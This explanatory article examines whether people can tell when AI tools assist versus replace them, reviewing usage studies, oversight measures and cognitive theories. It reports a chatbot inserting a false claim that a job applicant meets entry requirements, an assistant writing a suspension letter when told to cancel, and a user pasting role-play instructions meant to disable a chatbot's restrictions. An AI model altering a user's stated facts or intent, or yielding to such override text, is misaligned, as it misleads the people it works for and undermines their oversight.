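# Can people tell when AI is helping them and when it is replacing them? Human oversight of AI tools in everyday use

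## What it means for an AI tool to help or to replace its user

People now use AI tools for many everyday tasks, such as writing letters, planning trips, fixing spreadsheets and choosing what to watch. Many of these tools are assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which reply to requests in a chat window. Agents take a series of actions with other software, such as editing files or browsing, with few instructions in between. Recommendation systems select and rank what appears in a video feed or product list without any request from the user. Overseeing any of these tools means directing it, checking what it produces, and being able and willing to correct or reject the result.

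The same AI tool can assist a person or substitute for them. In assistance, which economists call augmentation, the person still does or directs the part of the task that matters, and the AI contributes to it. In substitution, or automation, the AI does that part and the person supplies little beyond the request. The two are hard to tell apart mainly because the part that matters varies with the person and the purpose. An office manager loses little by letting AI phrase forty routine emails, but a student on a writing course who lets it phrase her assignments loses the practice she enrolled for.

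One example is a job application letter from a new engineering graduate who wants a trainee post at sea but lacks a safety certificate mentioned in the advert. The finished letter explains why she wants to work for this company, describes her final-year project on underwater sensors, and states in one sentence that she does not have the certificate yet.

### Tasks, judgements and skills

An AI tool could take over the task of writing the letter. It could take over a judgement within that task, such as whether to admit to the missing certificate or gloss over it. Over time, it could also replace the user's skill at writing such letters unaided.

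A person can easily hand over a task while keeping the judgements it involves, or the reverse. A graduate who dictates every point and lets the assistant find the words has given up much of the task but still makes the judgements. If she asks the assistant what to say and then types it all out herself, she has given up the judgements, though she would probably look more hardworking. Handing a mental step to a tool while still judging the result, as people do with a calculator or a spelling checker, is called cognitive offloading. It counts as assistance only if the person actually judges the result.

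Loss of skill is harder to observe because no single letter shows it. The graduate might direct and check an assistant well on forty letters and still find the next one hard to write alone. Job loss is different because it happens when an employer stops paying someone for the work, whether or not an AI tool has taken over that person's tasks, judgements or skills.

### Sorting conversations into augmentation and automation

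The most widely used way to measure the split comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, had an automated tool, itself running on Claude, sort conversations from the company's chat site into five patterns. Two of the five count as automation:

- Directive: the user hands over a task and gets the result with minimal exchange.
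- Feedback loop: the user reports back what happened when they tried the output, typically by pasting in an error message, and the AI tries again.

The other three count as augmentation:

- Task iteration: user and AI refine a piece of work together.
- Learning: the user asks for an explanation.
- Validation: the user brings finished work and asks the AI to check it.

For the graduate, "write me a letter for this post" would be directive, "good, but lead with the project" would be task iteration, and "here is my letter, is it any good?" would be validation. Feedback loops are rarer with letters, but she would be in one if the employer's website kept rejecting the file as too long and she kept pasting the rejection notice into the chat. Anthropic (2026) kept the five patterns in a January report and found that "create" and "draft" were prominent in descriptions of tasks people handled directively,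 while "edit" and "revise" were prominent where they iterated.

The share of AI use that counts as augmentation depends heavily on how feedback loops are classified. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) describes them as users automating a task and giving feedback as needed. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), which reuses Anthropic's data, treats them as people iteratively refining the AI's output, and so counts them among the 78.7% of interaction patterns it classes as augmentation. Feedback loops make up 32.5 points of that total, so counting them as automation would lower it to 46.2%. Anthropic's classification seems better for the typical case, where someone relays one error message after another, because that person is only passing messages along. But the category also includes users who help diagnose the problem by telling the AI what must have caused the error.

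A more basic limit, which Handa and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could see only the chat. A user might ask for a letter and then rewrite half of it in a word processor, or check every claim against another source, and the record would still show a single directive request. In their results, business emails appeared mostly under directive use, and cover letters under task iteration. Perhaps people take more care over cover letters, or they may just do more of their revising inside the chat.

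### The Human Agency Scale

A two-way split also leaves out the degrees in between. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) proposed a five-level Human Agency Scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. At H1 the AI handles the task alone; at H2 it needs minimal human input; at H3 the human and the AI work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone; at H4 the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully; and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. They consider H1 and H2 suited to automation and H3 to H5 suited to augmentation, and stress that a higher level is not inherently better.

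The researchers first used the scale to rate tasks. They asked 1,500 American workers how much collaboration with an AI system each of their own tasks would need, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. A year later, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, applied the five levels to what people actually did in chats with Claude. This use of the scale is more helpful for questions of oversight. Applied this way, the levels would describe the graduate's letter roughly as follows.

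| Level | How the letter comes about | Who settles what it claims | Who settles the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, AI alone | An agent with standing instructions to find her work spots the advert, reads her CV from a folder, writes the letter and submits it | The agent | The agent |
| H2, minimal human input | She pastes in the advert and her CV, asks for a letter, glances at it and sends it | The assistant, from what the CV contains | The assistant |
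| H3, equal partnership | She proposes the sensor project, the assistant proposes admitting the missing certificate, and drafts go back and forth | Both | Both |
| H4, human leads, AI assists | She sets out what each paragraph must say, certificate included, and sends back two drafts | The graduate | Mostly the assistant, subject to her changes |
| H5, complete human control | She writes the letter and asks only about spelling, accepting or refusing each correction | The graduate | The graduate |

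All five routes can produce the same letter, word for word, because the advert, the CV and the conventions of the form leave a competent writer, human or AI, fairly little room to vary it. A recruiter cannot work out the level from the letter, and the graduate could not do so a year later if she had kept only the file.

Real usage provides a similar but less exact comparison. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared similar requests for blog posts and articles made in ordinary chat (or in Cowork, its agent for office work) and in Claude Code, its agent for programming. The median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The posts were of the same kind but not identical, though a reader who found one online could only guess which way it had been produced.

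That report also rates, from 1 to 5, how much freedom the AI had to make decisions, but this rating does not measure substitution. Translation scores low because the source text determines most of the answer, while building a website scores high. Yet a person who asks for a translation into a language she cannot read has handed over the whole task and cannot check any of the result.

The Human Agency Scale also has problems when it is used to rate conversations. In the 2026 study, Shao and colleagues gave their classifier the original definitions almost unchanged, so H4, "human leads, AI assists," still meant that the AI requires human input to succeed. But an AI can need input from a user who isn't leading, just as any assistant needs the graduate's CV, even at H2. In one sample chat that the paper labels H4, the user pastes in a long block of role-play instructions meant to switch off a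 chatbot's restrictions, then asks in one line for a complete guide to finding one's authentic self. The user controlled the format and tone, but the chatbot supplied all of the advice. The researchers found no sample chat that cleanly fitted H5. Even the experts in the 2025 study agreed only moderately when they rated tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.511. The levels are useful for describing a range of cases but unreliable for classifying borderline ones.

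### Why planning and execution need separate counts

The last two columns of the table do not always change together, and a single level cannot show when they differ. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, avoids this problem by counting decisions. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session and sorts them into two types. Planning decisions set the goal, the method and the standard for calling the work finished, while execution decisions settle the details, such as the code itself, the files it goes into and the commands Claude runs. It then credits each decision to the user or to Claude, which gives the user's share of each type. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

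Pooling planning and execution decisions would distort the measure, because execution decisions are usually far more numerous. Suppose the letter takes 5 planning decisions and 45 execution decisions about wording and order. One graduate makes all 5 planning decisions and leaves the rest to the assistant. Another leaves the plan to the assistant and changes 5 phrases. Each has made 10% of the 50 decisions. Counted separately, the first graduate made 100% of the planning decisions and 0% of the execution decisions, while the second made 0% and 11%.

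The amount of work the AI does is no better a guide to whether it is helping or replacing its user. Anthropic found that a typical prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output when its classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and 12 actions and 3,200 words when it rated the user an expert. People who know what they want can hand over more work at a time.

Still, planning and execution overlap, and they overlap most in writing. A real case similar to the graduate's letter appears in a chat that Shao and colleagues reproduce in their 2026 paper, from a public collection of chatbot logs. A user asks for a letter applying for a job piloting underwater robots, then for a version suited to a fresh graduate with no experience. In the new draft, the applicant admits to not yet having the industry's entry qualifications. The user asks what those are, and the chatbot's answer includes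 60 days of offshore experience. The user then asks for the letter to sound more professional, and in the next draft the chatbot writes that the applicant meets the entry requirements.

So a request about style changed a statement of fact about the person signing the letter. The user then asks for more enthusiasm about offshore work, which produces another draft with the same false claim, and for advice on file formats. The paper rightly presents the chat as an example of someone breaking a job into ordered steps. Anthropic's scheme would very likely class it as task iteration, and therefore as augmentation, yet a false claim went in even though the user steered at every turn. The user may have caught it later in the file, but a chat log would not include that.

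### Four senses of "telling"

Whether people can tell assistance from substitution involves four questions, illustrated here by the graduate's letter. The first is whether she can predict, before she opens the chat, if she will end up making the decisions or approving them. The second is whether she notices, while she works, when the assistant starts deciding what the letter claims. This depends on metacognition, a person's monitoring of their own thinking. The third is whether she remembers, at the interview a month later, which points were hers. Psychologists call this source memory, the memory of where an idea came from as distinct from the idea itself. The fourth is whether she detects a false sentence in the letter.

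A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. The graduate may know that the assistant wrote every word and still miss the false sentence. Or she may catch the sentence but sincerely believe, by the time of the interview, that she wrote the rest. Evidence should therefore be applied only to the questions it addresses. Anthropic (2025) reported that professionals described their AI use as more collaborative than it appeared in the company's chat records, although the interviews and the records covered different people. That finding has some bearing on noticing and remembering, but none on catching errors.

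### Follow rates and discrimination

Error detection is the easiest of the four to measure, since a researcher can plant a wrong answer and see who takes it. The basic quantity is the follow rate, the share of cases in which a user adopts the AI's answer. It needs separate counts for right and wrong answers, and the gap between them measures discrimination:

discrimination = follow rate on right answers − follow rate on wrong answers

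A user who adopts every right answer and no wrong one scores 100 percentage points. A score of zero means the user adopted right and wrong answers at the same rate, and a negative score means the user adopted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

A high follow rate on its own does not show poor oversight. If an assistant makes 100 factual suggestions for a batch of letters, 90 right and 10 wrong, a user who accepts them all has a follow rate of 100% and discrimination of zero. A user who checks carefully and accepts all 90 right suggestions and one of the 10 wrong ones has a follow rate of 91% and discrimination of 90 points. A third user accepts every other suggestion without reading it. Her follow rate of 50% looks cautious, but her discrimination is also zero because she has accepted half the right suggestions and half the wrong ones.

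The more accurate a tool is, the less the rate at which people accept its answers shows how well they check them. If a share *a* of the answers is right, a perfect checker accepts that share and someone who never checks accepts everything, so their acceptance rates differ by 1 − *a*. That difference is ten percentage points at 90% accuracy but only one at 99%, where an observer who saw only acceptance rates could barely tell the best overseer from the worst.

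Discrimination is also an incomplete measure. A user who follows 95% of correct advice and 45% of wrong advice scores 50 points, the same as a user who follows 55% and 5%, but accepts nine times the share of errors. A study should therefore report both rates. Discrimination can also be measured only for questions with a right answer, such as whether the graduate meets the entry requirements. Much of what people ask of assistants, such as whether her opening paragraph should be warmer, has no right answer.

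A low score also doesn't show why the errors got through. Overreliance means accepting wrong output that the person could have rejected. The graduate overrelies on the tool if she signs a letter that misstates her own qualifications, because she knows them better than anyone. But if the letter repeats a false report about the employer's unpublished plans, which she had no way to check, signing it is hardly a lapse in oversight. A common cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, even when checking would take only a few seconds.

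## Three views on whether users can tell

Even when checking an AI tool's work takes only a few seconds, people do it only if they think to. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how often people check, and about whether they know when they haven't. Some hold that users generally know what they have handed to an AI tool and stay in charge of it. Others think users tend not to notice when they hand something over. A third group thinks the user's awareness matters little, because the tool's design and the job's demands determine how much control anyone could have. Few writers hold any of these views in a pure form, but there are serious arguments for each.

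### Users know what they hand over

Someone who opens an assistant already has a goal, and she decides what to do with the reply. She can judge the result without following how the assistant produced it, just as someone who hires a plumber can check that the tap works without watching the soldering. Checking takes time, so a sensible user saves it for work where mistakes would do harm. She may only glance at each of forty routine emails, while the engineering graduate works through several drafts of an application letter. A chat history full of one-line requests may therefore be evidence of good judgement about what deserves attention. The difference that Handa and colleagues found between business emails and cover letters is roughly what we would expect if users check selectively in this way.

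The user also has information that nobody else has. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes this point against institutions that restrict how people use chatbots. Someone's use might extend their thinking, support it for a while or amount to a harmful dependency, and the user can often supply evidence the institution lacks to settle which. The graduate, for example, knows whether she had decided to admit to the missing certificate before she asked for a draft, which no chat log records.

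Many regular users describe themselves in these terms. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. (Several of the researchers work for Google, which makes chatbots.) Participants most commonly said that AI had made them more able to act on their own goals. One parent in Singapore had used it to learn enough about autism services to judge whether clinicians were competent. An American medical student laughed off an invented figure in some investment advice, saying he had never trusted the chatbot in the first place. He uses it anyway, which is a coherent way to treat a tool he considers unreliable. Another participant caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and did it in his head.

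Yet the medical student noticed the invented figure only after a long exchange, and Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not mean being more capable. The plumber comparison also assumes that users can inspect the result, as they can inspect a tap, but someone who asks for a translation into a language she cannot read is unable to check it. Checking more when more is at stake helps only if people recognise the stakes at the right moment. In the real chat about the underwater-robot job, the false claim came in with a request about style, which would not seem to call for careful checking.

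The weakest premise is that a user who sees the result remains in charge of it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant was told to cancel but, based on earlier exchanges, wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead. Three-quarters of the participants who were shown this letter sent it, and 11 of those who sent it still gave cancellation as their final intention. The others who sent it may have come to prefer a suspension, perhaps because the letter already asked for one.

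### The notebook argument

A bolder argument is that people can use a tool to think without handing the thinking over to it. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed that when something outside the body does a job we would call thinking if it happened in the head, that job is part of the person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 in the mind. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count that as thinking.

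Their best-known example extends the claim to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes. According to Clark and Chalmers, both of them believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before they looked or recalled, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They list four features of the case that make this plausible:

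1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They thought it debatable whether the fourth criterion was necessary, since people might acquire some beliefs without ever endorsing them. In 1998, they also thought the Internet would probably fail several of the criteria. A phone assistant that stores its user's projects and preferences comes much closer to meeting them. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely through personalised AI. His condition is "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026), summarising a paper Clark published in 2025,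 describes as critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading the person's own.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further than Clark. It proposes that an AI system becomes part of its user's cognition once the two adapt to each other, the system does the same work as the mental function, and it causally affects the user. It argues that anyone who accepts that minds are defined by what they do can reject this only by naming something the system still lacks. If that is right, asking whether an assistant has replaced the graduate's judgement may be like asking whether her own memory has replaced it.

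The third condition is the problem, because Otto trusts his notebook without checking it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people should not automatically endorse what a chatbot tells them, so a chatbot used carefully doesn't meet the condition: "it is consulted, not extended." They prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account of "AI extenders", which drops the condition and treats dependency and the decline of the user's own ability as real risks. Critics of AI use call it surrender when someone adopts a machine's answer without checking it. They see the habit that would make an assistant part of the graduate's mind as the sign that she has stopped thinking for herself.

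One way out is to check information when it goes in and trust it when it comes back. Otto satisfied himself about 53rd Street when he wrote it down, so he can reasonably rely on the entry later. An assistant would be like his notebook if it stored what the graduate told it about her qualifications and later repeated it, but not if it composed a new sentence saying she meets the entry requirements, because she would not have endorsed that claim before it appeared. Prior endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure of, therefore separates Otto from someone who will sign anything. Clark's "hygiene" looks like an attempt to restore this condition.

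Philosophers still dispute whether close coupling between a person and a tool ever makes the tool part of the mind, but the dispute has limited bearing on whether users can tell when AI is replacing them. If Clark and Chalmers are right that it can, a person who thinks with an assistant may have lost nothing, but she may still not know which parts of the thinking were hers. One of their footnotes quotes a science-fiction novel whose narrator asks "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" while linked to a computer that supplies facts directly to the mind.

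### How fluency could hide the shift

The argument that people don't notice when AI is replacing them starts from how they judge their own understanding. They can't inspect it directly, so they rely on cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind or how smoothly an explanation reads. These cues are fairly reliable when people work without help, because someone who doesn't understand something usually struggles to explain it.

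Suppose the graduate wants a paragraph that connects her sensor project to the company's survey work. If she writes it alone, she gets stuck on the connecting sentence, realises that she doesn't know what the company surveys, and goes to find out. If an assistant writes it, she gets a complete paragraph that reads easily. She mistakes that ease for understanding, and nothing feels difficult enough to make her stop. By the time of the interview, she may remember working out the connection herself.

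Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2), which begins when a person detects a conflict or feels unsure. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add AI as a System 3, outside the head. A quick, confident, well-phrased answer can prevent the doubt that would have triggered System 2, so the person never starts the deliberation that might have caught a mistake. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, which presents a questionnaire on how people monitor their thinking when they use AI, similarly warns that people may accept output without evaluating it because it is fluent, coherent and plausible.

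Shaw says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that doctors and lawyers hesitate, qualify their advice and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts listeners to weigh the advice. Chatbots give fewer of these signs, and they answer on any subject at any hour.

Shaw and Nave use this account to separate cognitive offloading from what they call cognitive surrender. In offloading, the person keeps reasoning and uses what the AI contributes. In surrender, the person has at most a brief intuitive reaction, then accepts the AI's answer as their own without verifying it. Nave says the AI then makes the decision and the person adopts it "without recognizing the transfer has occurred." In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Osmani describes offloading as delegating how to do something while still deciding what to do, which is close to the division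 between execution and planning decisions. He thinks most engineers move from offloading to surrender without noticing.

The argument is hard to dismiss because noticing itself requires deliberation. If the assistant's answer has kept System 2 from starting, the person has little ability to notice that it didn't start. Shaw and Nave write that users may not know when or why they have deferred. In their experiments, access to a chatbot raised people's confidence although about half of its answers were wrong, which is at least consistent with that claim.

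But failing to check is different from failing to notice, and the argument moves rather quickly from one to the other. A tired clerk can approve a draft knowing that she hasn't read it. The medical student expected errors and carried on. Shaw and Nave mostly define surrender by behavior, as adopting answers with minimal scrutiny, and a follow rate cannot show whether people knew they were barely checking. Shaw and Nave also don't regard surrender as always a mistake, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice available.

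Users also have cues other than ease. A person who types one line and receives three pages has strong evidence that she did not write them. The mechanism is more convincing for small shifts, such as a changed claim in the middle of a letter she mostly directed. Even then it isn't inevitable, because an answer that conflicts with what the user expected can prompt more deliberation, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* cites research finding that some students monitor their own work less when a chatbot helps them, while others think harder because they use it to compare options and get feedback over several turns.

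Better AI would not necessarily help with this. As assistants become more accurate, a smooth answer is more likely to be right, but its smoothness still doesn't show whether the reader understands it. The graduate's letters would contain fewer false sentences, but she could be just as mistaken about how much of them she could defend in an interview.

### When circumstances set the limits

An employer might give a clerk 40 AI-drafted replies to approve every hour, which allows 90 seconds for each. If checking one properly against the customer's file takes four minutes, she can check at most 15, and she may be well aware that the other 25 go out without a proper check. Default settings can have the same effect at home. If an agent submits job applications without asking unless the user turns on a confirmation step, a graduate who doesn't find that setting won't see the letters.

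*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It is about chemical plants and similar process industries, with examples from flight decks. Designers there automated whatever they could and left the human operator with the rest, which mostly meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs them just when the plant is behaving strangely.

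A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and it would be just as impossible for an operator who understood the situation perfectly.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets blamed when such arrangements fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that the reactor needed. The control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water, so they had to infer it from a tank reading that was misleading. Newspapers blamed human error. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local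 police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode.

Elish writes about perceived blame rather than legal liability, but the pattern also applies to ordinary software. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. An agent that requires its user to click "allow" before each step works in much the same way. The click makes the user responsible for the step, whether or not she has seen enough information to judge it.

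In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) raised the same doubts about laws and official guidance that put a person in charge of automated decisions. Green compared what 41 policy documents require of people with research on how people work alongside algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Green also argues that such policies make things worse by giving a "false sense of security", which lets agencies adopt faulty systems and pass the blame down to front-line staff. Green would instead put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight of it works, and win public approval before using it.

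All three writers are concerned with the person operating the AI. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, thinks that research on oversight focuses too much on this person and neglects the people whose futures a system helps to shape. Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit for how people start a new course of life. They opt when they face the choice and make it their own, convert when something overpowers their judgement and gives them new values, and drift when inertia or procedure carries them along. AI can make drifting look like opting. The graduate might ask an assistant which careers suit her, compare its ten suggestions carefully and choose one. She has checked everything on the list, but the assistant had already determined what counted as realistic. Ji stresses that this can happen even when people have plenty of options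 and feel no pressure.

Ji's argument covers only large decisions that are hard to reverse, so it has little bearing on how someone words an email. It also needs a way to tell illusion from ordinary influence. Parents, teachers and recruiters have always made some futures look more realistic than others. If people can be under the illusion while having plenty of options and feeling no pressure, it is hard to say what observation would count against the argument.

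The comparison with control rooms also has limits. Much of what Bainbridge and Elish describe depends on people having to respond to events quickly, whereas the graduate can close the chat, reread the draft tomorrow or show it to a friend. Her position becomes more like the plant operator's when she uses an agent that changes files faster than she can read them. Green's evidence comes mainly from officials who use risk scores and similar tools, although Green considers much of the analysis relevant outside government.

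Circumstances also can't explain everything, since people use the same tool in different ways, as the experts and novices in Anthropic's study of Claude Code did. And awareness still matters when circumstances are the problem, because somebody has to notice that 90 seconds isn't enough before anyone can ask the employer for more time. The clerk is the person most likely to notice.

### Where the views part

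These positions can all be true of one person in the same week. The graduate might direct the writing of her letter well but miss a false sentence in it, then start a temporary job approving drafts under time pressure. But the positions lead to different expectations on six questions. There is now direct evidence on some of these, including the chat logs that Shao and colleagues analysed.

| Question | If users know and stay in charge | If the shift goes unnoticed | If circumstances set the limits |
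|---|---|---|---|
| What do users actually do? | They direct and check, and do more of both when more is at stake | They check little once the output reads well | It depends more on time, settings and employers than on the person |
| Do they know what they do? | Their accounts roughly match the record | They overstate their own part | They may know, but can do little about it |
| Do they catch errors? | Usually, where the error would matter to them | Fluent errors get through and confidence stays high | Only with enough time and information to check |
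| Are feeds different from assistants? | Yes, if users set no goal; less so if they train the feed deliberately | Not much, since neither requires deliberation | Yes, because the company chooses what to rank and what users can adjust |
| Does skill last? | People keep practising the skills they value | It fades before they realise | It fades when the work no longer calls for it |
| Can rules or design hold the line? | Good controls are enough, because people will use them | Only design that interrupts easy acceptance is likely to help | Rules have to bind employers and providers |

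## How much people direct and check AI assistants in ordinary use

Usage records suggest that people direct AI assistants fairly often, but the records contain much less evidence of checking. The best evidence on directing comes from a 2026 study by Shao and colleagues, who applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 conversations with Claude. The conversations come from users on free or individual paid plans over about two weeks in April and May 2026, and exclude Claude Code and Cowork. The human led and the AI assisted (H4) in 72% of them, while the AI worked largely or entirely alone (H1 or H2) in 18.2%.

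Where the classifier could rate the stakes, 56% of conversations involved a task that was at least "consequential", meaning that it affected outsiders, would be hard to undo or could cause serious losses. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were rated "high stakes", the top category, which includes contracts and regulatory filings.

People also seemed to put in more effort when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which users took the output unmodified fell from 21% to 13%. Users substantially reworked the output in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks and 60% of those about consequential ones. This fits the view that people save their attention for work where mistakes would do harm.

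For high-stakes tasks, though, reworking drops back to 52%, while the share of users who mainly ask for explanations rises from 11% to 21%. In their results, Shao and colleagues describe these users as scrutinising the output closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry that human oversight may weaken "precisely where it matters most." Either interpretation could be right, because someone who asks what a contract clause means may be about to renegotiate it or sign it, and the chat log probably isn't enough to tell which.

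### Different levels of control over similar tasks

How much people direct the AI varies widely by type of task. The AI worked largely alone in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides and 53.3% of those about converting documents, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical questions. Yet nearly every type of task included conversations across the whole scale. Shao and colleagues conclude that users decide in each conversation how much control to keep.

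Some of this variation must come from differences between the jobs, because the categories are broad. "Presentation deck creation" could cover both a school talk and a pitch to investors. The variation therefore doesn't clearly count against the view that circumstances set the limits.

The low figure for medical questions is also less reassuring than it looks. H4 requires only that the AI needs human input, so a patient who answers the chatbot's questions and then does whatever it recommends could easily count as leading. The same problem affects help with broken hardware, where the AI worked largely alone in 4.2% of conversations. The user has to press the buttons and report what happened, even when the AI is making the decisions.

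Another of the study's findings suggests that the 72% figure overstates how often users lead. Shao and colleagues also rated how far users broke their work into steps, and 41% of conversations got the lowest rating because the user asked for the whole output at once. Most requests gave vague, high-level goals. The researchers call the prevailing approach "autonomous delegation rather than step-by-step management", which is hard to reconcile with humans leading nearly three-quarters of the time. A user who makes a short request can still lead if she knows exactly what she wants and rejects what doesn't fit. But many of the 72% probably just supplied information that the AI needed.

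### How a model sorted the conversations

Shao and colleagues used a Claude model instead of human readers to answer a fixed set of questions about each of the quarter of a million conversations, such as how the user engaged with the output. To test each question, they hand-labelled ten chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and compared their labels with the model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers reworded the questions until the labels matched on all the sampled chats.

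Ten chats is a very small sample. A classifier that is right only 74% of the time would still label all ten correctly about once in every twenty attempts, even if the chats were new. The researchers had already used these ten to improve the wording, so perfect agreement on them is even weaker evidence of accuracy.

They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations to see whether the answers spread across the categories. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels divide evenly. The question about engagement with output scored 0.80. The measure helps weed out questions that get the same answer every time, but it doesn't test accuracy, since a model that picked labels at random would score close to 1.

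WildChat is also a poor substitute for Claude's own traffic, because it contains more casual and creative use. In its account of giving outside researchers access to this traffic, Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that the published accuracy figures for its analysis tool come from labels of what a conversation was about. These figures therefore don't measure how well the tool judges who was leading.

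The study followed some of Anthropic's advice for avoiding bad labels. Its questions about control and engagement used fixed categories, which are better for estimating how common something is, and included a "not applicable" option so that the model didn't have to choose a category that didn't fit. The trend across levels of stakes may be more reliable than any single percentage, since random errors would tend to weaken a trend rather than create one. But the same kind of model judged both stakes and engagement from the same transcript, and it might rate long, detailed conversations higher on both, which alone could produce a trend like this.

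The researchers could not check for this because they never saw any Claude conversations. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them on its own servers and returned totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations. Anthropic could review the paper for privacy, confidential information, material that might help people misuse Claude, and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings. It has published the totals, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic, but they can't check whether a particular conversation was labeled correctly.

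### Reworking an answer without checking it

Even perfectly accurate labels would not show how often people check AI output, because none of the classifier's five categories records whether the user compared the answer with anything else. The categories are using the output directly, trying to understand it, adapting it, critiquing it and rejecting it. "Direct use" means taking the output without follow-up questions or edits. "Adapt" means changing it significantly to suit one's own situation, possibly through more back-and-forth with the AI.

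Someone who checks every figure in a paragraph against other websites and then copies the paragraph into a report would count as a direct user. The person who asked for a more professional tone in the underwater-robot letter, and got a false claim added as a result, would probably count as adapting it. Shao and colleagues point out that users may edit an answer after the chat ends, so the true rate of unmodified use is probably lower than recorded.

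The study has some evidence closer to checking. About half of the conversations contained what the researchers call friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Users took active steps to deal with it in 78.7% of those cases, for instance by supplying missing material or rewording the request. The outcome was productive 81.5% of the time when users challenged the AI's reasoning and 76.8% of the time when they corrected a factual error. A mistake that neither the user nor the classifier noticed would not appear as friction.

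### Directing an agent

Agents make directing and checking easier to separate, because a person can set the goal and then leave the agent to work. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code credited users with about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. It also found that a typical session had about four rounds of prompting. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred, along with 2,400 words of output.

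Users who made more of the decisions themselves also saw Claude's work more often. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per prompt. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. Users who left the planning to Claude therefore had fewer natural points at which to notice if the plan was wrong.

However, experts set off longer chains of actions than novices and still got better results. Sessions with users rated as novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success means that the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, not that the user had checked the work. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice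 and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most of the gain.

The study can't quite show that experts can safely hand over more because they check better. Its classifier rated expertise from how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude which rules a script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong. The classifier would call the accountant an expert partly because the accountant oversees the work well.

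The 70% figure has a similar difficulty. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If a user picks the first of three, it isn't obvious who made the decision, because Claude had already ruled out everything else.

### Approving less and interrupting more

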